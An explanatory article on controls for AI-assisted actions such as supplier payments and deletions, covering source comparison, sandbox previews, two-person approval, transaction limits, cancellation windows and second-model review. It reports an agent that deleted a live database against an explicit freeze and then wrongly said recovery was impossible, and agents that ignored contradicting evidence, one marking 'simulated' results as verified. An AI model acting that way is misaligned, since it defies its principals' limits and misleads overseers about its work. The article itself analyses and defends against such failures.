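# Two-person approval, source comparison, transaction limits and cancellation windows as safeguards for AI-assisted decisions

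## What are these safeguards, and which errors do they address?

Source comparison, sandbox previews, two-person approval, transaction limits and cancellation windows are controls that organisations apply to decisions an AI system prepares or carries out, such as paying a supplier, deleting a customer's records, issuing a prescription or stopping somebody's benefits. They govern what happens to the system's output before it takes effect and for a limited time afterwards, but do not make the system itself more accurate.

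An AI-assisted decision can leave almost everything to a person or almost nothing. A system may read an invoice and recommend that a clerk pay it, and the clerk then makes the payment. Or the organisation may use an AI agent, an AI system that carries out actions through software tools as well as producing text, and the agent makes the payment itself. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes four levels of human involvement with agents:

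- The agent proposes and a person approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs consent at significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent needs consent only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent needs no consent, though somebody may audit its actions later.

The same model can work at any of these levels. The levels differ in the agent's instructions and in when the organisation requires a person to be involved.

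Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls, each a single request from an AI model to another piece of software. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. These figures are a weak guide to accounts departments, because Anthropic's own model made the judgements and nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering. A survey by the market research firm IDC found that 24% of organisations had AI agents in production in their finance work, according to Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026), which lists invoices and payments among the processes where companies now use them.

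### The path of one payment

A company's AI agent might prepare the payment for a $3,000 supplier invoice. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on designing such systems, divides an agent's action into preparation, validation, approval, a last recheck, execution and a receipt.

Before any money moves, the agent writes a proposal that specifies the supplier, account number, amount (here $3,000), date and invoice. This detail matters because an instruction like "pay this month's suppliers" lets the agent decide recipients and amounts while it is already paying, so nobody can review them before approving the payments. The payment software then validates the proposal by checking that every field is there, that the supplier exists in the system and that the agent has permission to request such a payment, but a payment to a thief's account can still pass all of these checks.

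*Source comparison* checks the facts behind a decision against a separately produced record. For an invoice, that could be the purchase order, the delivery note, or the account number in the signed contract. A second copy of the invoice would not help, since it repeats any error in the original.

A *sandbox preview* shows what an action would change without changing the live system. For a payment, it might list the receiving account, the amount, and everything the company has already paid that supplier this month. For a deletion, it might show how many records would be deleted.

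*Two-person approval* requires two different people to authorise an action before it takes effect. The second person's check is independent if they decide without seeing the first person's result, and primed if they have already seen that result or the AI's answer.

Approval is useful only if the system carries out the action people approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so an agent cannot alter the payment afterwards. The UT Austin lecture describes one way to do this, in which software calculates a digest of the proposal, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the text, and stores it with the approval. In the lecture's example, the approval lapses after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before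 execution, the software calculates the digest again and rechecks the conditions the approver relied on. If anything has changed, it stops, and the agent must prepare a new proposal.

The two-person rule began as a protection against theft. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, found it in use by 1855, when a British railway company carried gold in safes with two locks that took different keys. Thieves with helpers inside the company copied both keys. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised that vaults be opened and closed in the presence of two people, and by 1914 a safe-deposit box required one key from the customer and another from the company. Early locks on American nuclear weapons, from about 1958, used two separate combinations. A memorandum accompanying a 1962 order by President Kennedy listed a single deranged individual among the dangers such locks should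 guard against. All of these measures stop one person from acting alone, but to catch an honest mistake, the second person must also know what a correct action looks like. The US Air Force now requires this knowledge of people who work on nuclear weapons.

*Transaction limits* cap the size of an action, and software usually applies them last. A hard limit stops the action, and neither the agent nor the person acting can override it. A soft limit only produces a warning, which the person can dismiss. A cumulative limit caps the total of all actions in a period, which matters when an agent can make hundreds of small payments in a few minutes.

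The next step is the *commit*, when the proposed action changes the live system or reaches an outside party. A *cancellation window* is a set period in which somebody can still stop or undo the action. The company can delay the commit, for example by holding a payment in a queue overnight, or it can let the action go ahead and keep the earlier state, as when a deleted file stays in a backup for 30 days. Once the window has closed, the company can only take a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets the original action but can't erase it.

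Source comparison, previews and approval all come before the commit and aim to prevent the error, but they work only if a person or some piece of software recognises that this particular payment is wrong. Limits and cancellation windows mainly contain the damage when that fails. A limit works without anyone judging whether the payment is correct, which is its great advantage but also the reason it blocks correct large payments along with mistaken ones. A cancellation window does depend on somebody noticing the error, but it gives them more time, and Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. Limits can also prevent errors outright, as when a hard limit blocks a mistaken payment of $30,000.

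### Five kinds of error

The errors themselves fall into five kinds, according to what is wrong with the action at the commit.

Sometimes an action's only flaw is that it is based on a *wrong fact*. For example, an agency might stop a benefit because its file lists another person's income, or a company might pay in full for goods that never arrived.

With a *wrong recipient or target*, the action itself is right and lands on the wrong person, account or record.

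An error in the *amount* can be very large when software works unattended. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that a trading bot sent a stranger 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, worth roughly $250,000 at the time.

A *duplicate* repeats an action that was correct once.

The last kind of error is an *action nobody requested*. In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit erased a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, although he had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. According to the UT Austin lecture, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore, and the agent's credentials still gave it access to the live system.

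The kinds of error overlap. If a fraudster persuades a company to change a supplier's bank details, the wrong information in the supplier file sends a payment to the wrong recipient.

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a month, averaging $3,000 each, or about $30 million in total. Twenty of the payments are wrong. For simplicity, this example assumes that each of the 20 should have been for $3,000 or should not have been made at all, and that the company recovers no money.

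| Error | Payments a month | Loss on each | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient: falsely changed bank details | 8 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| Wrong amount: ten times too large | 6 | $27,000 | $162,000 |
| Duplicate | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Nobody requested it: goods never ordered | 2 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| All errors | 20 | | $204,000 |

Each oversized payment loses the company $27,000, because it owed $3,000 of the $30,000 it paid. Only six of the 10,000 payments are oversized, but they cause almost four fifths of the total loss. A safeguard that caught only the other 14 errors would catch most of the errors but save just $42,000.

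Real companies probably have a different mix of errors. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reported on $240 billion of company payments that Trustmi, a software firm, screened over a year. About 2% of that money was in payments with errors that Trustmi says it prevented. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of that 2%, data-entry mistakes 20% and currency mismatches another 20%; the rest involved the wrong business entity or a missing step. Trustmi has an interest in a large total because the figure counts its own successes. Still, the invented company loses only about 0.7% of what it spends, and duplicates play a much smaller part there than in Trustmi's data.

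Each safeguard catches some of these errors better than others. Comparison with the purchase order exposes an amount ten times too large, and also exposes goods that nobody ordered, because they have no purchase order. It can miss a duplicate invoice unless the record also shows that the company has already paid, because the second copy matches the order as well as the first did. A preview makes an extra zero easier to see but doesn't help reveal a thief's account number, which looks like any other. A hard limit somewhat below $30,000 stops all six oversized payments but lets every false payment of $3,000 through. Approval and cancellation could in principle stop any of the 20 errors. How much of the $204,000 they save depends on their detection rate, the share of real errors that a safeguard catches.

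### What can be undone

How much checking an action needs before it is committed depends heavily on whether its effects can be undone or offset afterwards. Actions are usually classed as reversible, reversible at a cost, or irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines these classes exactly and adds one for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. An action *a* is reversible if a second action *a*⁻¹, done after *a*, returns the world exactly to its earlier state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further action leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is prohibitive. The idea comes from 1987 database research on long transactions whose completed steps a system may later have to offset one by one.

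Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that once an agent has carried out a compensable action that turns out to be unwanted, somebody must bear the burden of compensating for it, however good the AI model is. A better planner cannot unsend an email, for example. Only changing the tools or the workflow helps, for instance by putting the irreversible step last.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing a change exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything the agent did may meet only the first condition.

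Classifications differ on actions that reach outsiders. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because nobody can make the reader forget it, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both views are defensible, since a correction repairs a wrong delivery date well enough but does nothing for a patient whose diagnosis went to the wrong address.

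Any count of irreversible actions needs some caution. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. The two results are compatible because Waghmare and Sufi counted available tools, while Anthropic counted each use of a tool, and an agent may read a thousand files for every message it sends.

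People at the scene can misjudge reversibility too, and so can the agent. After the Replit deletion, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. It was wrong: saved checkpoints brought the data back, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

Several schemes tie the strength of approval to these classes. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the UT Austin lecture, external actions such as sending email need one person's exact approval, and destructive actions need two people's approval or an emergency procedure. But Waghmare and Sufi point out that reversibility and severity are different. A compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives, while a mistaken $3 payment may be impossible to recover but not worth a second person's time.

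Supplier payments are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Zhai and colleagues class a settled financial transaction as irreversible, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes an interface that marks such steps so that users do not mistake them for ones they can roll back. But whether a company can recover a payment depends largely on who received it. Of the invented company's $204,000, $174,000 went to genuine suppliers in duplicate or oversized payments. Those suppliers may well return the money or set it against the next invoice. The $24,000 in the falsified accounts is less likely to be returned, because the people who hold it took it deliberately.

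## What does comparing independent sources catch?

To compare sources, an organisation lists the facts an action depends on and finds a separately produced record for each. It then decides how far the two may differ and what happens when they differ by more. The company in the example might use this list for its supplier payments:

| Fact | Separate record | Permitted difference | If they differ by more |
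|---|---|---|---|
| The company ordered the goods | Purchase order | None | The payment stops and a clerk asks the department concerned |
| The goods arrived | Warehouse delivery record | None | The company pays only for what arrived |
| The amount is right | Price and quantity on the order | 2%, but at most $5 | A clerk asks the supplier for a corrected invoice |
| The invoice is still unpaid | Past payments against the same order | None | The payment stops |
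| The account is the supplier's | Account holder's name at the supplier's bank | Small differences in spelling | A clerk calls the supplier |

In a three-way match, accountants compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $30 each, the warehouse counts 100 on arrival, and the supplier's invoice is for $3,000. The three records agree, so the payment can go ahead. If the AI agent misreads the invoice and proposes paying $30,000, the order shows that the amount is too high. If only 90 chairs arrive, the invoice still agrees with the order, and only the warehouse's count shows that the company owes $2,700. To catch duplicate payments, the software must also track how much of each order the company has already paid for.

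Small differences between an invoice and an order are normal, because of rounding or delivery charges, and investigating all of them would take up most of a clerk's time. But if the company accepted any invoice within 2% of the order, suppliers could overcharge it by up to $600,000 on $30 million of payments, almost three times what its 20 wrong payments cost. Limiting the accepted difference to $5 per invoice would reduce the maximum overcharge to $50,000.

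Ordinary software can make these comparisons once the figures are in separate fields. If the AI agent reads the three documents itself and reports that they match, the company depends on the same agent for both the payment and the check.

### Copies and separate records

Comparing two records misses an error only when both contain the same wrong value. Suppose each record has the wrong amount in one case out of 100. If the errors are independent, both records are wrong in one case out of 10,000, and even then the two wrong amounts will usually differ. But if someone copied the second record from the first, the comparison misses every error in the first, which is one case in 100 again, and adding a third copy wouldn't change that.

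It isn't always easy to recognise when one record has been copied from another. An agent that can't find a purchase order might create one from the invoice, and the two will then match. If a clerk has updated the supplier file from a fraudster's email, the file will match the fraudster's invoice. To judge whether a record is independent, a reviewer has to know who entered the value and where they got it.

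A separate record can expose errors that nobody could find by reading the payment file alone. The US Treasury screened about 1.1 billion federal payments in fiscal 2026. Cohen (2026), in *Treasury says it screened 1.1 billion federal payments worth $3.7 trillion*, reports that the department identified and returned about 13,500 payments, worth $175 million, that would have gone to people who had died. That is about one payment in 81,000, so a check like this has to cost little per payment and raise almost no false alarms.

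### Payee names and call-backs

The order and the delivery record describe the goods, but neither shows who owns the account on the invoice. *New name check rules will alert bank customers* (Little, 2018) reports that people making British bank transfers entered the payee's name, but banks did not compare it with the name on the account. The UK introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for payment providers in the euro area on 9 October 2025.

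Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes how, when a payer starts a transfer, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name belongs to the account. The answer is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification isn't possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name the payee's bank holds. The payer then decides whether to send the money. The bank's record is a good second record for a company because a fraudster who forges an invoice can't edit the name at the bank.

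Correct payments often fail the check. *Verification of Payee* (Cazenave and Hollette) reports that in France, in the December and January after the launch, 66% of checks produced a match, 13% a close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* gives Luxembourg's first results as 60% matches, 19% close matches and 14% no match, with verification impossible in the other 7%. Hardly any of these mismatches can be fraud, because fraud made up about 0.0015% of the money that people and companies in France sent by transfer in 2025, according to figures presented for the country's payment-security observatory in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (Beau and Lasalle, 2026).

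Most problems come from comparing names. Companies trade under names that differ from their legal ones, and Cazenave and Hollette describe payers who copied a name from an official bank document and still didn't get a perfect match. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* adds that some payment systems shorten long names, and that the check may reach only the main account when the money is meant for a sub-account. Cazenave and Hollette would rather compare VAT or company registration numbers, which leave less to interpretation.

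By the end of 2025, more than 330 organisations were using the UK's service and making over 2.7 million checks a day, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report*, from the operator of Britain's payment systems. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team that built the service, reports that since the launch, claims for money sent to an incorrect account have fallen by 59% as a share of transfers, and losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20–40%. These are before-and-after comparisons from somebody with a stake in the service, and other changes in the same years may explain part of the fall. I expect the reduction in misdirected payments to hold up better than the reduction in fraud, because fraudsters can adapt to the check.

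It is too early to make a similar comparison for the EU-wide check. In France, losses from fraudsters who trick people into making online transfers rose from €244 million in 2024 to €376 million in 2025, but the check existed for less than three months of 2025. In a Latvian survey from February 2026, 68% of people had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer, according to Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*. At one Australian bank, customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). Some of those payments were probably correct, since so many mismatches are false.

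Fraudsters have already found ways around the check. An anti-fraud coordinator quoted by Cazenave and Hollette describes fraudsters who tell a company that the check works better for individuals and ask it to name the supplier's finance chief as the payee. The name and the account then match because the fraudster chose both. The company can catch this only by comparing the payee's name with the name on its contract.

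A *call-back* uses the supplier's own knowledge as the second record. When a request to change bank details arrives, a clerk calls the supplier on a number the company already had, for instance from the signed contract, and asks for the account number. The clerk doesn't use the phone number in the request because it may be the fraudster's. It's safer to have the supplier read out the account number than to read it to them, because a busy person may confirm a number without checking it. MultiLine's *VOP User Guide* (2025), for users of a Luxembourg banking platform, recommends confirming payment details through a reliable channel before approving a transfer that failed the name check. Calls take time, so a company can make them for changed accounts but probably not for 10,000 payments a month.

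### How many alarms are real

Suppose all these comparisons together catch 14 of the example company's 20 wrong payments, and wrongly flag 2% of the 9,980 correct ones. The 2% comes to about 200 payments, so the clerks receive 214 alarms a month, and only about one in 15 is real. In general, if a check has detection rate *d* and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct payments, then among *E* wrong and *C* correct payments

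share of alarms that are real = *dE* / (*dE* + *fC*).

Because *C* is so much larger than *E*, the false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Even a check that caught all 20 errors would give about 10 false alarms for each real one. If the false-alarm rate were halved to 1% at the same detection rate, one in eight alarms would be real. At ten minutes each, the 214 alarms take about 36 hours of work a month.

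Whether that work saves more than it costs depends mainly on the six oversized payments. If the 14 errors caught include all six, the company saves $186,000, compared with $42,000 if they include none. A check that caught 70% of each kind of error would save about $143,000 a month on average and leave about $61,000 in losses.

The payee-name check would do much worse than 2% if the company applied it to every payment. At the French rate of 19%, it would flag about 1,900 correct payments a month, and even if it caught all eight falsified accounts, only about one alarm in 240 would be real. But all eight involve changed bank details, so the company could run the check only when it sets up a new payee or changes an existing one, as Scottish public bodies do (Green and Abbott, 2025, *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention*). If it adds or changes 300 accounts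 a month, the check would produce about 63 alarms, of which up to eight would be real, and a clerk could call all 63 suppliers. The French figures come mostly from individuals and single payments, so a company with a well-kept supplier file might get fewer false alarms.

### Checking the live system again

Records can also go out of date while an agent is working. An agent might read at 9:00 that a supplier's invoice is approved and pay it at 9:05, after a colleague has withdrawn the approval. Having the agent reread the record just before it acts shortens the gap between reading and payment but doesn't eliminate it.

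Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how much the gap between checking a record and changing it matters. They used sixteen operations on a real database, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access, and timed another program to change the data after any check had finished. When the software checked the record and then made its change as a separate step, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe change, the same as with no check at all. The remedy is to make the check part of the write, so that the database accepts the change only if the conditions still hold at that instant.

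The number of harmless actions the database blocks depends on what it checks at that instant. Zheng and colleagues tried three versions, and all three stopped every unsafe change that broke one of the conditions they had listed. The first version blocked an action whenever anything in the system had changed, so it also blocked the action in every case where the change was harmless. The second blocked it only when the particular record had a new version number, which still stopped it in 80% of the harmless cases. The third tested the relevant facts directly and stopped it in none of them. For a supplier payment, a version check would hold up the money because somebody had corrected the supplier's phone number, but a direct test of the facts would hold it up only for something like a new account number or a withdrawn approval.

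The fact check depends on somebody knowing which facts are relevant. When the researchers added five hazards that their list of conditions didn't cover, the check missed all five.

In one version of the test, the second record wasn't really separate, because the database compared the current version number with the number the AI model had written in its proposal. Some of the models, which were all small, often wrote a different number from the one they had been shown. Occasionally that number happened to match the new version, and an unsafe change went through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions, but never when the surrounding software kept its own record of the version the model had read.

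### Can one AI model check another?

A company might instead have a second AI model review the first one's payments. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistake, and several recent measurements suggest that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mainly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third that random choice would produce. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

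Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases, and at 7.7 times that rate they would coincide in about 4.9%. The second model would then be wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, so it would catch roughly 40% of the first model's errors instead of 92%. If the same held for payments, a second model would catch about eight of the company's 20 errors. Judging answers is a different task from checking invoices, so the real number could be well above or below eight.

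Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the models always err together), the number of independent models that would provide as much information is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. That number would stay below 2.6 however many similar models were added. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

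A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. For a payment system, this suggests treating disagreement between models as a reason to pause and review the payment, but not treating agreement as proof that the payment is correct.

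A second review may still catch more errors if a different model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

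Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with small, freely downloadable models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms as reviewers.

Giving the models different tasks makes them somewhat less likely to make the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a test in which models turned the requirements for a program into formal logic twice. When both versions were wrong, they contained the same error in 25.2% of pairs written in the same formal language and 21.9% of pairs written in different ones. On a second set of problems, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

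Checking a different record should help more than using a different model, because two models that read the same forged invoice cannot find the supplier's real account number. The second model could calculate what the company owes from the order and the delivery record alone, and ordinary software could then compare the two models' amounts.

### Evidence that agents ignored

A correct record can stop an error only if a mismatch with it has consequences. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one from start to finish and recording where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and which safeguards could have reached it.

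In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), Claude found that evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in material an agent had received but no agent mentioned it, though in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the same false belief.

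This is a good reason to have software stop a payment when the records disagree, instead of passing the mismatch to the agent as one more thing to consider.

Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan, instructions or stopping rule again. An independent judge who read the evidence the agent hadn't used could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and checking the agent's beliefs against the live environment could have caught it in 43%. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages are estimates of what might have helped.

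No human annotated the same runs for comparison. As an indirect check, people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark in 59% of cases. Some difference is expected because an error can begin well before the decisive mistake. The study included only failures, which is a more serious limitation for anyone designing an alarm. Successful runs may also contain a lot of contradictory evidence, such as outdated web pages, and an alarm that responded to all of it might go off constantly. None of the runs changed a system shared with outsiders, so the study can't show how often agents would ignore a mismatch before paying somebody.

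### Accurate facts, bad decisions

A payment can pass every comparison and still be a mistake. If the company orders 100 chairs it has no use for, or the buyer accepts twice the normal price, the order, the delivery record, the invoice and the account will all agree. Comparison with the order only tests whether the company is paying what it agreed to pay, so somebody else has to judge whether the purchase and its price were reasonable.

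Comparing sources does not catch some frauds. Little (2018) reported that the British name check would not stop purchase scams, in which a victim pays in advance for goods that don't exist. The seller uses their real name and account, so the bank correctly reports a match. Correct records can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Australia's Robodebt scheme used genuine tax data but calculated benefit debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year.

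Some facts have no second record. A consultant who bills for 40 hours of advice may be the only person who knows how long the work took. The company can compare the hourly rate with the contract, but it has to rely on a manager's opinion of whether the advice could plausibly have taken 40 hours.

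## What can a sandbox preview show before an action takes effect?

Separate records can confirm every fact behind a request, but they don't show what the action will do. Suppose an employee of the example company asks the AI agent to delete "old test records" from the customer database. The test records exist, they are old, and the employee has the right to delete them. But the agent turns the request into a filter for every record with no order in the past two years, which matches 40 test records and 12,000 real customers. No purchase order or contract would expose the mistake, but a preview that counts the matching test records and customers separately would.

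### Ways to compute a preview

In a *dry run*, the software works out which records an action would affect and then stops. Google's *Criteria-based delete*, a design rule for Google's services, makes this the default for bulk deletions. A program sends a filter and gets back a count of the matching records and a sample of their names. The service deletes nothing unless the program sets an option named "force". The count may be an estimate, and Google suggests a sample of about 100 names, which may be random or just the first matches.

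Whether a preview reveals a mistake depends on which records it shows. A random sample of 100 from the 12,040 records would usually contain no test records, so anyone who read it would notice the problem. If the service lists the oldest matches first and the company created its test records when it set up the database, a preview of the first 40 would show only test records. A random sample is less reliable when only a few of the matches are wrong. If the filter matched 12,000 test records and 40 customers, a random sample of 100 would miss every customer about 72% of the time.

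Some dry runs go through almost the entire real process. In a dry run, Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, fills in default values and validates the change as usual, skipping only the final step of storing it. Values that the system generates, such as ID numbers, will probably differ in the real run. Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the change itself, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out. A company that wants its agent only to preview changes must put other software between the agent and Kubernetes.

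A *difference view* compares the current state with the proposed one and lists what would change. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks, reads the state of the live system, compares it with the desired configuration, and lists the changes needed to make them match. For a supplier file, a difference view would show the old account number next to the new one, which is more useful than a note that one record will change. Users can make Terraform faster by skipping the step that reads the live system, but the list may then be wrong.

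Other actions are too complicated to predict, such as running a script that changes different files depending on what it finds. The software can run the script on a copy of the system and record what happens to the copy.

Messages and payments need *staging*, which holds them in a queue until the commit. The approver can then read the actual message instead of a description of it. But a queued message gets no reply, so staging doesn't suit a task whose next step depends on one, such as asking a supplier for a corrected invoice.

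### How Cordon holds back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a copy with a queue. It sits between an agent and its tools and releases nothing until it has checked the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they may send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

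When the agent changes a file, Cordon applies the change to *shadow state*, a private version of the files. The agent's later steps read from this version, so it can build on its own work while everybody else still sees the original. If the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the working folder, runs the command in the copy with network access blocked by default, and records which files it created, changed or deleted. Outgoing messages go into a queue, which Chen and colleagues call the effect outbox. Each entry contains the recipient, the content, the approval status and a key that helps prevent duplicate sends.

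Cordon also records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the log even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form. Before the commit, Cordon checks these links together with the changed files, the waiting messages and the agent's permissions. If everything passes, it writes a list of what it is about to commit, copies the changes to the real files only if they still match the list, and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

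Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks to test this. Without a safeguard, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Existing defences, adapted for the test, stopped 14 before the commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, each faced five different tasks, so the total of 14 doesn't show what several of them would stop together. The researchers also built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so its score shows that the mechanism works on those risks, but not how often it would catch errors that no rule describes.

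One task closely resembles the deletion of the 12,000 customers. The agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it was free to delete files, so an ordinary sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon ran the command on its copy, counted more deletions than its policy allowed and discarded them all. The rule limits only the number of deletions, so a command that deleted three vital files would have passed.

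The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the approver accepted every request. Waiting for approval accounted for the whole increase. Excluding the waits, tasks took about a quarter less time than without Cordon, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Cordon stopping long harmful sequences early. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. Cordon evidently didn't prevent ordinary work, but these scores don't measure how many unnecessary approval requests someone would have had to answer.

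Discarding staged changes is also easier than repairing real files. In 15 trials of tasks that had gone wrong, Cordon typically restored the earlier state in about four milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Standard restore commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, typically left 73 unwanted differences, and the task could never resume. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

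### How much belongs in one unit

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this to everything an agent does for a task, including its tool calls, edits and external actions. The effects become visible only if all the required steps and checks succeed. If any fail, the system rolls back what it can and compensates for the rest.

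Sun and colleagues measured the quality of data analysis, not whether harm was prevented. On 104 tasks, their agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code running the same AI model. With another model, the gap was much smaller, at 77.4% against 74.2%. In a test more relevant to previews, they let failed attempts leave traces in the agent's files and memory, and its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. The agent worked in steps smaller than a task. In each step, it explored the data, ran its code, checked the result, and either committed the step or tried again.

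The right size for a unit depends on the work. If the agent pays an invoice and the software crashes before marking it as paid, the next run may pay it again, so the payment and the mark belong in one unit. But if the company treated all 10,000 monthly payments as one unit, 20 wrong payments would hold up 9,980 correct ones, so each payment and its mark should be a separate unit.

Even a small unit of work can't include the bank's payment, because the bank won't reverse it if the company's software crashes. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique key, so that the payment service makes it only once even if the software sends it several times. Arcjet's *How do I prevent an AI agent from taking irreversible actions?*, a security vendor's guide, recommends basing the key on the approval, so that one approval can't produce two refunds.

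### Which figures come first

An approver may look at a preview for only a few seconds, so the figures most likely to expose a serious mistake should come first. For the deletion, they might look like this:

| Figure | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Target | Customer database: 12,000 customers and 40 test records |
| Environment | Live system |
| Count | 12,040 records; the employee expected about 40 |
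| Total value | $900,000 in unpaid invoices linked to these records |
| Reversibility | Partial: last night's backup lacks today's changes |

The environment belongs near the top of the preview because the same deletion would be harmless in a test database. The expected count is useful because software can compare it with the real one. If the employee enters "about 40" with the request and the real count is 12,040, the software can stop the deletion before anybody reads the preview.

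In a large batch of payments, an error can be too small to notice in the total. The example company's six oversized payments add $162,000 to about $30 million, or roughly 0.5%, which is well within normal monthly variation. The preview should therefore also list the payments that differ most from what each supplier usually receives, and all six would probably be near the top of that list.

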